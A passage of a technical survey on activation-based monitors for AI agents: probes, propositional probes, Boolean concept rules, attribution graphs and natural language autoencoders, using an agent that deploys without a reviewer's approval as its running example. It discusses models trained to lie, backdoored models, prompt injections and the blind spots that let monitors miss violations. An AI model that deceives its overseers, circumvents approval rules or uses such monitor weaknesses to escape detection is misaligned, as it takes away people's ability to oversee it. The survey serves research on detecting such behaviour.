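The probe detected a text banner, and the malicious message made no measurable difference compared with gibberish. Given the 0.718, the probe may still be somewhat sensitive to meaning. But with only 20 test pages per condition, all the text comparisons are imprecise, and the 0.489 is compatible with values from 0.33 to 0.65.

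### Harmful requests and legitimate work

Authorisation raises the same difficulty for requests. An engineer analysing malware in an authorised investigation uses the same vocabulary as an attacker who wants to deploy it. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On broad test data, where harmful and harmless requests differed in topic, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.996. On 70 matched pairs with the same topic and a similar form, it fell to between 0.701 and 0.860.

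At their original thresholds, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests in the matched pairs but also blocked 69–99% of the harmless ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, they blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests. The same thresholds blocked at most 1.2% of XSTest, a standard collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous, so testing on XSTest alone would not have revealed the problem.

The information was available in the activations. In the three models Schwarz tested this way, new probes trained on matched pairs reached an AUROC of 0.980–0.995 on held-out pairs. But a simple text classifier trained on the same pairs reached 0.955, so the pairs must also differ systematically in their wording.

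### When two properties always coincide

Deception and prompt-injection probes have the same problem as a probe trained only on affirmative plans, where "mentions hiding" and "circumvents the rule" always have the same label. In the usual injection data, injections tend to appear late and in long documents. In Apollo's instruction pairs, the word "deceptive" appears in the instructions for examples labeled deceptive, and no honest speaker describes a lie.

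Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls complete agreement of this kind perfect aliasing and studies it in a game. The prompt states that an access flag is 0 or 1, and a user who is either an ally or a rival asks for its value. The model should tell allies the truth and give rivals the opposite value:

| User | Flag | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
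| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

A researcher might train a truth probe only on the rows with allies, since the model is honest with them. In those rows, the flag and the prescribed answer are identical, so training a probe to predict either one gives the same weights.

In rival trials, the truth and answer labels are opposites. Suppose a probe gives scores of 3 and 2 to two rival trials where the flag is 0, and −1 and −2 to two where it is 1. It ranks all four pairs the wrong way round for truth, so its AUROC is 0 as a truth probe and 1 as an answer probe. The two AUROCs add up to 1 for any scores, because swapping the labels reverses the correct order of every pair.

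Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B for playing the game until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, the probe trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth when tested on rivals. A probe trained on allies and rivals together, with the true flag as the label, reached 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu didn't test how much that contributed.

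The geometry resembles that of truth probes that fail on negated sentences, with the rival in the place of "not". But a probe trained only on allies can still work on rivals. Jayabahu tested Llama 3.1 8B with different instructions for the game and found two probes that were both perfect with allies. On the same rival trials, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. More testing with allies could not have shown which probe would work with rivals.

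### What Jayabahu recommends

The main recommendation is to train on honest and deceptive cases together, which breaks the coincidence. For the reviewer example, the training data would need to include both obeying and circumventing plans that mention approval. Jayabahu also recommends randomizing the model's answer letters in each trial. In the game, "L" might stand for 0 in one trial and 1 in the next, so a probe can't succeed by predicting the letter.

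A comparison between prompts or models should include one probe that stays fixed. If researchers train a new probe for each condition, a change in the score may come from the probe rather than the model. Across 14 versions of the instructions, newly trained probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 with rivals, while a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Fixed probes aren't always better, though, since some worked poorly on a related task.

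Researchers should also report the model's behaviour separately for each true answer. Two models in the study gave rivals the same answer every time, whatever the flag was. That answer was false about half the time, which looks like unreliable deception if the cases are combined. Finally, researchers should adjust the token position to each model's chat format and report the uncertainty of every result.

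These recommendations address only the coincidences a developer can think of. They also require labelled examples of deception, which may not exist for a model nobody has caught deceiving. The score of 1.000 is weaker evidence than it looks because the prompt states the flag, and the probe may read a copy of it. When a model had to work out the flag by comparing two quantities, the probe was at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, which suggests the probe can also read a fact the model has inferred. But that model lied to rivals only some of the time.

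One of the control tests in Jayabahu's paper makes aliasing a plausible cause of earlier deception probes' failures for instruction pairs, though Jayabahu doesn't claim that it caused them. In that test, probes could tell honest from deceptive instructions even while the model processed inserted replies that gave no value for the flag and so couldn't be lies about it.

### Four cells for one rule

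A developer can test for these problems by varying the topic and the verdict independently. Suppose the rule requires the reviewer's approval for every release, and the reviewer hasn't replied yet:

| | Plan obeys | Plan circumvents |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions approval | "Deploy after getting the reviewer's approval" | "Deploy without getting the reviewer's approval" |
| Doesn't mention approval | "Keep the change on the test server tonight" | "Release the change to customers tonight" |

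The top row tests whether the monitor can tell the two kinds of plan apart when the topic doesn't distinguish them. The bottom row tests whether it detects a violation when the plan doesn't mention the rule. The right label also depends on context, because releasing the change tonight is fine if the reviewer approved it this morning. The test should therefore include cases where the plan's wording stays the same and only an earlier message changes.

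An overall AUROC can hide a complete failure in the top row. Imagine 100 circumventing plans, 95 of which mention approval, and 1,000 obeying plans, 50 of which do. An invented monitor always scores a plan that mentions approval above one that doesn't, and otherwise does little better than guess:

| Circumventing plan | Obeying plan | Share of all pairs | Circumventing plan scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
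| Mentions approval | Doesn't | 90.25% | 100% |
| Mentions approval | Mentions approval | 4.75% | 52% |
| Doesn't | Doesn't | 4.75% | 50% |
| Doesn't | Mentions approval | 0.25% | 0% |

Its overall AUROC is

0.9025 · 1 + 0.0475 · 0.52 + 0.0475 · 0.50 + 0.0025 · 0 ≈ 0.95

Among the plans that mention approval, the AUROC is 0.52. If all four cells contained the same number of plans, this monitor's overall AUROC would be only about 0.51. Developers should therefore report the AUROC within the top row, whatever mix of plans they use.

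They should also report detection and false alarm rates there, at the threshold they intend to use, because AUROC alone can mislead. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports that a probe for falsified claims by agents had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 18.9% of the cases when allowed to flag 1% of neutral turns. In Schwarz's matched pairs, the harmful request scored higher than its partner 83–93% of the time, yet no single threshold separated the two groups well.

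### Role swaps and unfamiliar wording

The four cells test negation but not roles, so the developer should add role swaps in active and passive wording, and a case where the agent approves its own change.

Some wordings should appear only in the test. A probe trained on the top row could learn that "without" marks a bad plan, and would then flag "deploy without delay once the reviewer approves". Leaving out a few sentences at random wouldn't reveal this, because "without" would still be in both the training and the test data. The developer should instead hold out whole word families, for example by training on "approval" and "without" and testing on "sign-off", "consent", "skip" and "bypass". This can matter a lot, as Kale and Vishwanath found when their new probe flagged 11% of harmless notices in the formatting used in training but 49% of the same notices in two other attack formats.

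It is useful to compare the probe with a classifier that only counts words in the text. If the classifier does as well, the probe's score is no evidence that it detects a relation. Role swaps make this comparison especially informative, because counting single words can't separate "The reviewer approved the agent's change" from the same sentence with the roles swapped, which contains the same words. A probe that only matches the classifier may still be worth using, because it takes little compute and could work when the model doesn't write down its plan, though this comparison can't show that.

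### Control tasks

Training a probe on random labels shows how much it can simply memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, did this for probes that identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb. In their control task each word had its own random label, so "cat" might always have label 17. The difference between the accuracies on the two tasks is the probe's selectivity:

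| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

Both probes look equally good on the real task, but the neural network can memorise so well that its 97.3% score is much weaker evidence about the activations.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such a control task doesn't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the ideal probe just memorises each word's label. A control for plans could avoid this by shuffling the real labels within a topic. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) similarly shuffles labels only among activations at the same position in a text, so a probe can learn which positions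 tend to be positive but nothing more. Probes trained on the real labels beat these controls by an average of 0.28 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

In the reviewer example, the developer would shuffle the labels "obeys" and "circumvents" among the plans that mention approval, and separately among those that don't. A probe that relies on the topic would do about as well with the shuffled labels as with the real ones. Shuffling can't expose a shortcut such as the word "without", which correlates with the real labels, so the developer also needs the held-out word families.

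### The closest published test

There appears to be no published test that matches plans that obey a rule with plans that circumvent it, varies whether they mention the rule's key concept, and swaps the roles. The closest is CAPE-Bench, which Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram built to study agents that exceed their authority (*The Agent Knew*, 2026). It has 24 kinds of task, such as exporting data or granting access. Each has two versions that differ in one fact, such as a line in a policy, which determines whether the agent may take a critical action.

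The researchers trained linear probes on four open models with 20 to 30 billion parameters. The probes read the activation at the end of the agent's reasoning, just before it acts. The negative examples included the same action when it was allowed, so recognising the action wasn't enough to identify a violation. On new scenarios, the probes had an AUROC of 0.94 within each kind of task, and they flagged 84–98% of the violations and 7–14% of the authorised critical actions. On task families absent from the training data, the AUROC was 0.81.

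This is good evidence that a linear probe can tell an authorised action from an unauthorised one when its training requires it to, but weaker evidence that activations offer more than text. Once the agent had written its plan, a language model that read the reasoning did slightly better overall than the probes. On the matched pairs, even a word-based classifier did at least as well as the probes, because the text stated whether the agent had permission.

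The task is also easier in one respect than judging a plan by its wording. A violation in CAPE-Bench requires that the agent take the critical action and lack permission. A weighted sum can detect this combination with a threshold that neither condition reaches alone. No such threshold exists for the exclusive-or in the example with "show", "hide" and "not". Fayyazi and colleagues varied the permission but not the plan's phrasing, so a probe could pass their test and still fail to distinguish "do not deploy without approval" from "deploy without approval".

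## Can a monitor read propositions instead of single concepts?

A probe with a single score detects only what its developer trained it to detect. A more general monitor would turn activations into propositions, which are statements that link items, such as LivesIn(Alice, Paris). Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) built a small version of such a monitor in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. It relies on binding IDs, the tags models use to mark words that belong together.

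### How propositional probes work

The researchers used Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Their texts described two people, each with a name, a country, an occupation and a favourite food.

Domain probes find these items, with one probe for each domain, such as names or countries. The country probe has a direction for each of 16 countries. To get the direction for Italy, the researchers averaged activations from training texts that mention Italy and subtracted the average over all countries. At each token, the probe picks the country whose direction has the largest dot product with the activation. If every product is below a threshold, it reports no country.

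The next step is to work out which country belongs to which name. For this the researchers looked for a binding subspace, a small part of activation space in which items that belong together look similar:

1. They took a text with two names and two countries and moved both names' tags to their midpoint. They did the same for the countries, so the model could no longer tell who lives where.
2. They considered adding a small vector x to a name and a small vector y to its country.
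3. They calculated how x and y together change the probability of the right answer.

The combined effect is large only if the model treats x and y as matching tags. The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, gives this effect for all possible x and y. Its 50 strongest directions, out of 5,120, form the binding subspace. The calculation used 20 short texts and took about five hours.

The similarity of two tokens s and t is then

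d(s, t) = σ₁²·a₁·b₁ + σ₂²·a₂·b₂ + … + σ₅₀²·a₅₀·b₅₀

where aᵢ and bᵢ measure how far the two activations extend along direction i, and σᵢ is the strength of that direction in the Hessian. The probe links each attribute to the name with the highest similarity.

Take "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome." Suppose that the domain probes have found all four items, and that the binding subspace has only two directions, with σ₁² = 4 and σ₂² = 1. With invented coordinates in brackets, the similarities are:

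| | Alice (1, 0.5) | Bob (−1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Paris (0.8, 0.2) | 3.3 | −3.1 |
| Rome (−0.9, 0.4) | −3.4 | 3.8 |

The output is LivesIn(Alice, Paris) and LivesIn(Bob, Rome). The type of attribute determines the predicate, so a place always produces LivesIn and an occupation always produces WorksAs. If Alice lived in Rome and Bob in Paris, the two cities would swap tags and the propositions would change, but a list of concepts would stay the same.

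Building propositions from parts saves a lot of training, because the method needs only 131 directions and one similarity measure to cover the 4,260 propositions that the 60 names and 71 attributes allow. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) used an earlier method, which encoded each candidate proposition as a sentence with a language model and compared the encoding with activations at chosen tokens. That method could also test relations between two objects, such as "the key is in the box", but someone had to list the candidates.

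### Accuracy and unfaithful answers

Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences, then tested them on short stories with the same facts and on Spanish translations of the stories. For comparison, they asked the model questions such as "What is the occupation of John?"

Each text had six true propositions. An output counts as exact if it contains those six and nothing else. The overlap is the number of correct propositions in the output divided by the number of distinct propositions in the output and the true set combined. An output with five correct propositions and one wrong one has an overlap of 5/7, or 0.71.

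| Test | Model's answers: exact | Model's answers: overlap | Probes: exact | Probes: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 100% | 1.00 | 97% | 0.99 |
| Stories | 93% | 0.98 | 55% | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 40% | 0.78 | 26% | 0.78 |
| Template sentences, prompt injection | 7% | 0.49 | 98% | 0.99 |
| Stories, prompt injection | 4% | 0.48 | 55% | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, prompt injection | 6% | 0.51 | 24% | 0.76 |
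| Spanish stories, backdoored model | 0% | 0.00 | 9% | 0.68 |

On ordinary stories, asking the model works better than using the probes. Most of the probes' errors there probably come from finding the items rather than pairing them. The four domain probes found the right items in 85–99% of stories. If their errors were independent, all four would be right in only 68% of stories, not far above the 55% for complete outputs. But pairing does depend on the binding subspace. Replacing it with a random subspace reduced the overlap on template sentences to 0.33, the value three correct pairings out of six would give.

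The prompt injection put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" at the start of the text, which ruined the model's answers but hardly affected the probes. For the backdoor test, the researchers trained the model to answer questions about Spanish texts wrongly. The probes still recovered most of the facts, but exact matches fell from 26% to 9%, so the training also disturbed the activations that the probes read.

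A third test used texts that state the genders of people in stereotypically male or female jobs. Both the model's answers and the probes were more accurate when the text fitted the stereotype, but the probes were much less biased. Some of the bias is therefore already present when the model links gender to occupation, so a monitor that reads those links will also be biased.

These tests show that a model can keep a correct record of a text while answering wrongly. They are less informative about plans. An instruction to give opposite answers doesn't change the meaning of the story, so it isn't surprising that the record stays correct. When an agent forms a plan, there may be no text that states the right propositions, and the monitor has to read an intention.

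### What the propositions leave out

The pairing partly depends on word order. When a text introduced two friends and then gave the second friend's country before the first friend's, the probes got both countries right 44% of the time. Random pairing would do so 25% of the time, and pairing by order alone would always fail. In most of the errors, the probes assigned both countries to the same person. Forbidding this raised accuracy to 76%, but a monitor of approvals couldn't use that fix, because one reviewer may approve several changes. With three people, the similarities failed to separate the second person clearly from the third.

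The similarity is also symmetric, so d(s, t) always equals d(t, s). This is harmless for people and countries, because only the person can be the resident. But if "model" and "user" both belong to an act of deceiving, a high similarity between them doesn't show who deceives whom. Feng and colleagues leave roles of this kind for future work.

They also didn't test negation. For "Alice does not live in Paris", the domain probes would presumably find Alice and Paris, and the pairing step would link them and output LivesIn(Alice, Paris), the opposite of what the text states. A probe for polarity could add a third field to the proposition, but it would have to attach each "not" to the right link.

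The list of predicates is also fixed in advance, so a probe for LivesIn and WorksAs will never output "the agent copied the reviewer's password". *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a complete log of a model's thoughts would have to include propositions that nobody anticipated, which propositional probes can't produce.

Facts that change are even harder to read. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested whether probes could read the contents of boxes after a text described objects being moved between them. In Llama 3.1 70B, the activation at the final token didn't consistently contain the current state of all the boxes. If a reviewer approves a release and later withdraws the approval, a monitor may similarly have to find both events in the activations at earlier tokens and work out for itself whether the release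 is still approved.

### Boolean rules over concepts

A monitor can also look for combinations of concepts without pairing them. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) defined 23 "cognitive elements", small units of what a model is doing or discussing, such as making a threat or talking about taxes. They had the model revise sentences that express an element while thinking about it, and recorded the output of the model's attention layers. They then trained a small network on 300 examples per element to estimate which elements are active at each token.

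Rules then combine the elements with AND, OR and NOT. The rule for scammers who pose as a tax authority is "threaten AND taxation". In the tests, an element counted as present if it had appeared at any token in the conversation so far.

The researchers tested nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, racist content and romance scams, on Mistral 7B. The rules had an average AUROC of 0.99, with almost no false alarms on harmless conversations about the same topics. A classifier trained directly on the same kinds of misuse reached 0.97, but it flagged 7% of the harmless conversations on average and 35% of those related to phishing. Dividing a harmful activity into parts therefore made the monitor more precise, and added less than 1% to the time per token.

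The false alarm rate may be higher in practice. It was 8.8% on one public dataset of ordinary conversations and 0.8% on another. The paper's comparison of activation types gives a rate of 14% for e-commerce scams, where the main results give 0%. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training sentences and the misuse conversations, so they may share a style that real attackers wouldn't use.

GPT-4 did about as well as GAVEL at finding the same violations in the plain conversations. But when the researchers diluted the harmful content with harmless chat, GPT-4's detection rate fell to 12% for delusional conversations and 15% for election propaganda, while GAVEL stayed above 85% in every category. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the gap may be smaller with a current one.

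### "Deploy AND NOT approval"

None of the nine rules uses NOT, so GAVEL's results don't show how well it works for missing concepts. For the reviewer example, an obvious rule is "deploy AND NOT approval". Suppose the reviewer hasn't replied, and the detector responds to each concept regardless of how the sentence uses it:

| Plan | "Deploy" | "Approval" | Alarm | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
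| Deploy tonight | Present | Absent | Yes | Yes |
| Do not deploy tonight | Present | Absent | Yes | No |
| Get the reviewer's approval, then deploy | Present | Present | No | Yes |
| Deploy without the reviewer's approval | Present | Present | No | No |

The rule catches an agent that never considers approval, which a monitor that searches for the word "approval" would miss. But NOT here means that a concept is absent, whereas "without" in a plan means that an event doesn't happen. The first two plans have the same elements as each other, as do the last two, so every Boolean rule gives the same result for both plans in each pair.

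Keeping track of the whole conversation makes this worse. Once "approval" has appeared anywhere, "NOT approval" is false until the conversation ends, so an agent that mentions the review rule in its first message could then deploy anything without triggering an alarm. If the monitor checks only the last few hundred tokens, it may miss an approval that the reviewer gave earlier and flag a plan that follows the rule.

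A developer could define narrower elements, such as "obtaining approval" and "evading approval". GAVEL's existing "Grant/Approve" element would be of little use here because it means urging the user to grant access. GAVEL labels each training sentence with only one element, so sentences about obtaining approval would also train the detector not to report evasion. The rule could then be "deploy AND evading approval", without NOT. However, the detector would have to recognise the relation itself, and only a test on minimal pairs could show whether it does.

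### Multiplying parts of an activation

A linear probe can't compute an exclusive-or from separate features, but a probe that multiplies them can. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extended linear probes with products of up to five entries. With products of two entries, the score is

score = b + w·z + λ₁(u₁·z)² + λ₂(u₂·z)² + … + λ_R(u_R·z)²

where z is the average activation over all tokens. Training sets the directions u and their weights λ. Squaring a weighted sum multiplies its entries with each other, so these terms can represent products.

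In the example with "show", "hide" and "not", x is 1 if the plan mentions hiding and n is 1 if it contains "not". The squared term (x − n)² is 1 for both circumventing plans and 0 for both obeying ones. The probe therefore needs only one extra direction, provided the activation contains x and n as separate features.

For an activation with 5,120 entries, a linear probe has 5,121 adjustable numbers. Learning a separate weight for every distinct product of two entries would add about 13 million more, while the formula above with 64 squared terms adds about 328,000.

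Oldfield and colleagues trained their probes on a dataset of 86,800 harmful and harmless examples. They measured F1, which combines the share of harmful requests caught with the share of alarms that are correct. In four models, a probe that multiplies two entries scored between 0.7 points below and 1.5 points above a linear probe. Allowing products of up to five entries gained 0.04 to 1.35 points. The gains are small, but topic and wording may be enough to classify most of these requests, so the result is weak evidence about whether the probes detect relations. The researchers expect such probes to need extra protection against overfitting when data are scarce, but they didn't test them on small datasets.

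Multiplication also can't restore information an earlier step removed. In the toy example with the reviewer and the agent, swapping the roles left the average activation unchanged, so any function of that average gives both sentences the same score. Dawlah and colleagues found that a quadratic probe on J-space stayed near chance for roles.

### Reading two tokens together

To compare participants before averaging, a probe can multiply the activations at two tokens s and t:

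score(s, t) = h_sᵀ·M·h_t

The binding similarity has this form with a symmetric M. An asymmetric M can distinguish the order of the two vectors. For example, if M has a 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere, the score of (1, 0) followed by (0, 1) is 1, and the score in the reverse order is 0. A developer might train an asymmetric M to give a high score when s approves t, and then test it on both orders.

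For activations with 5,120 entries, M has 26 million entries. Few developers will have more than a few thousand labelled plans. Even a linear probe can usually fit any labels on up to 5,121 examples perfectly, so a perfect score on the training data is no evidence that the probe has learned the relation.

Feng and colleagues found that a subspace trained directly on examples can overfit. They trained a 50-dimensional subspace on 128 examples and could use it to swap the tags of the first two people in a text, but not those of the second and third. When they used it to pair items in the template sentences, the overlap was 0.35, barely better than the 0.33 for a random subspace. The subspace they derived from the Hessian, which is based on how the model uses its tags, reached 0.99.

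The probes that Zhang and McCoy derived from a tensor product code also need no separate training for "reviewer as subject" and "reviewer as object". They could output "approve(subject: reviewer, object: request)". To use them on plans, a developer would still have to work out the agent from the grammatical roles, because the subject of a passive sentence is usually the patient.

Reading several tokens also makes a monitor less fragile, even when it doesn't multiply them. *Latent Undertow* tested a prompt-injection probe that reads a single position. At a 1% false positive rate, about three ordinary typos per message lowered its detection rate by 12 percentage points. Combining several positions reduced the loss to at most 0.5 points for typos in one place and about 3.8 points for typos throughout the message. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts often fail on long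 ones. Pairing probes would need tests on both typos and long texts, especially for agents whose approval requests and deployments are thousands of tokens apart.

### Tracing the chosen action

An attribution graph shows how much each active concept contributes to the model's next word. It could reveal whether "approval" promotes or inhibits "deploy". To build one, researchers replace each MLP with a transcoder, a network that approximates the MLP's output as a sum of a few interpretable features. They can then trace each feature's influence along linear paths to the next word's score.

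Suppose a feature for "approval received" has strength 2 and each unit adds 1.5 to the score of "deploy", so it contributes +3. If "approval missing" has strength 1 and each unit subtracts 4, it contributes −4. In an agent that follows the rule that deployment requires approval, both contributions should be sizeable and have these signs. If "approval missing" is active but contributes almost nothing, and the agent chooses "deploy", it may be ignoring the rule. It may also have concluded that this release needs no approval, so a person would have to check.

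Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, tested how far such graphs identify features that matter. They built one graph for the next word and another for the score of a linear probe, then removed the features that appeared in only one of them. These are the results for a toxicity probe in Gemma 2 2B:

| Features removed | Average probe score | Next word changed |
|---|---|---|
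| None | 102.5 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% |
| Only in the next word's graph | 101.8 | 100% |

A model can thus represent a concept strongly through features that don't affect its next word. A high score for "approval" doesn't show that approval influenced the decision, although those features could still affect later words.

The method was less reliable for truthfulness. Removing the probe's own features lowered the truthfulness score only from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed the next word in 25% of cases. In Llama 3.2 1B, the removal didn't change the score. These models are very small by current standards, and none of the tests involved plans or rules.

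The graphs are also weak on binding because following linear paths requires treating the attention pattern as given. A graph can show that information moved from "reviewer" to "approved" without showing why attention connected those two words, which is the step that binding tags affect.

No published figures appear to exist for the false alarm rate of attribution graphs as monitors, or for the compute needed to run them. They certainly need more compute than probes, because developers must train transcoders for each model and trace influence backwards for every decision they examine. Developers could sensibly use them to investigate alarms from a monitor that needs less compute. They could also trace a probe's score, as Palit and colleagues did, to check whether an "evading approval" probe relies mainly on the word "without".

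### What each method can express

The table compares what the outputs can express, assuming that the model has the necessary information and the detectors work:

| Method | Presence | Boolean combination | Pairing | Named role | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of concepts | Yes | No | No | No | Only through words such as "unauthorised" |
| GAVEL | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only the absence of an element |
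| Products within an averaged activation | Only as part of one score | Yes, if trained | Only if it survives averaging | Only if it survives averaging | Possible, but untested on plans |
| Propositional probes | Yes | With added rules | Yes | Only if the type of item determines it | Untested |
| Products of two tokens, asymmetric M | With added domain probes | With added rules | Yes | Possible, if trained | Needs a polarity probe |
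| Zhang and McCoy's role probes | Yes | With added rules | Yes, within a sentence | Subject and object | Untested |
| Attribution graph | Yes | No | Not directly | No | Shows inhibition of an action, not negation in a plan |

A monitor for the reviewer example would need several of these abilities at once. It might output "approve(agent: reviewer, patient: release, polarity: negated)", and a rule could then flag any deployment of that release. Nobody appears to have tested such a monitor. Its errors would also accumulate. If it identified the agent, patient, action and polarity with 95% accuracy each, and the errors were independent, it would get the whole proposition right only 81% of the time.

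## Does describing activations in words or questioning the model recover the relations?

"The reviewer did not approve the release" gives the action, both participants and the polarity in one sentence. A monitor that could write such sentences about a model's activations wouldn't need a separate probe for each part or a fixed list of predicates. Several groups have trained language models to do roughly this, producing free-text readouts that either describe an activation or answer questions about it. But a language model can write "the reviewer approved" just as fluently, so a readout that can express a relation may still get it wrong.

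### Answering questions about activations

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026), in *LatentQA*, fine-tuned a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. The training answers come from context that the researchers already know. For example, when a user asks an assistant to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics, the training question is how the assistant engages the user, and the right answer mentions such paradoxes. The fine-tuned model beat other probing methods at uncovering hidden system prompts and at extracting relational knowledge, meaning facts that link one thing to another. Extracting such facts is a different task from working out who did what in a particular sentence.

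Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such decoders on more varied data, including classification tasks and predicting the text around an activation. They found that these oracles also worked in settings very different from their training. In one test, a model plays Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without saying it, and the oracle has to name the word.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) repeated this test with five secret words in versions of Qwen3-8B. For models that gave hints willingly and had trained only on the game, a standard oracle named the word 94% of the time. An oracle trained on activations from a model hiding the same word named it 35% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models hiding other words. Probes could still find the word inside the oracle that failed to report it. An oracle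 trained on an agent that always works under an approval rule could similarly fail to report approval.

Naming a secret word also tests only one concept, so a bag-of-concepts monitor could pass. An oracle's answer about a relation is harder to trust because the question names the concepts involved. An oracle asked "Did the reviewer approve the agent's request?" can give a plausible answer without finding the relation in the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that simple rewording shifted their own oracles' scores by up to 10%. When asked why a model had answered a question about electronic locks as it did, one oracle invented a story about memorable brand names. Developers could at least ask each question again with the roles swapped, and distrust an oracle that says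 "yes" both times.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, developed natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to avoid leading questions. An NLA has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training has these steps:

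1. Claude Opus 4.5 summarises many text snippets, with a focus on what a model would use to predict the next words. Both parts learn from these summaries and the activations at the end of the snippets.
2. The verbalizer writes a description z of a new activation h.
3. The reconstructor reads z and produces an estimate ĥ.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for a small error ‖h − ĥ‖², while ordinary training makes the reconstructor more accurate.

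The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. An NLA that always output h̄ would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The summaries alone brought the score to 0.3–0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6–0.8.

This score doesn't measure whether a description is true, so the researchers also tested whether NLAs help people or AI agents investigate a model. In one test, an AI auditor had to discover the hidden motivation of a model that Anthropic had deliberately misaligned. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that auditors with an NLA succeeded 12–15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools.

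A smaller experiment comes closer to testing polarity. A system prompt told Claude Opus 4.6 that even numbers earned a reward, and the model then gave even numbers when a user asked for an odd one. The researchers edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers were penalised, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. The reconstructor can therefore turn opposite words into a difference that changes the model's answers. But the researchers supplied the edited description, so the experiment doesn't show that the verbalizer would pick the right word.

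Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested how descriptions respond to arithmetic on activations, such as "king − man + woman". In four models, the descriptions named the expected word (here "queen") 80–87% of the time when the activations came from the words' own tokens. They almost never named the subtracted word. Subtraction therefore changes the description, but the verbalizer omits the subtracted concept instead of writing "not a man". If a model represents "without approval" partly by suppressing approval, the description might likewise never mention approval.

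### Invented details

NLA descriptions contain many false details. One description of a text about Korean historical records included a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were true more often than specific ones, and that claims repeated at several tokens were more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training even as reconstruction improved.

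This pattern is awkward for monitoring. In the reviewer example, "approval" is the theme, and the details are who approved what and whether the approval happened at all.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims by having a language model judge reward true statements during a short final phase of training. When they applied a similar reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judge could check claims only against the text and its likely continuations, so claims about the thinking of the model being described earned neither reward nor penalty. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, changed the reconstruction goal instead. Their natural language autoencoder models the range of activations that fit a description, which curbed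 the growth of invented details in three model families.

Bazzani and Mossing also tested a loosely relational question, whether a misleading hint had caused a model's wrong answer. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training rounds, and giving the NLA more layers and earlier tokens didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing suspect the activations may hold little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

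### Why a good reconstruction can have the wrong roles

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. A short calculation can extend their point to roles, though this is an argument and not an experimental result.

Suppose that, after subtracting the average activation, "The model deceives the auditor" gives c + r and "The auditor deceives the model" gives c − r. The shared part c covers the topic, participants and style, and r is at right angles to c. Suppose also that r accounts for 2% of the variance and the NLA gets everything else right. If the description swaps the roles and the reconstructor takes it literally, the error is 2r, which has four times the squared length of r, so the FVE is 1 − 4 · 0.02 = 0.92. If the description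 omits the roles, the FVE is 0.98. Both are well above the 0.6–0.8 of real NLAs.

The reconstructor also learns how far to trust the verbalizer. If the verbalizer gets the roles right with probability q, the best strategy is to scale the stated role difference by 2q − 1. The share of variance lost is then 4q(1 − q) times the 2%:

| How the verbalizer states the roles | q | Variance lost |
|---|---|---|
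| Always correctly | 1 | 0% |
| Correctly three times out of four | 0.75 | 1.5% |
| At random | 0.5 | 2% |
| Always reversed | 0 | 0% |

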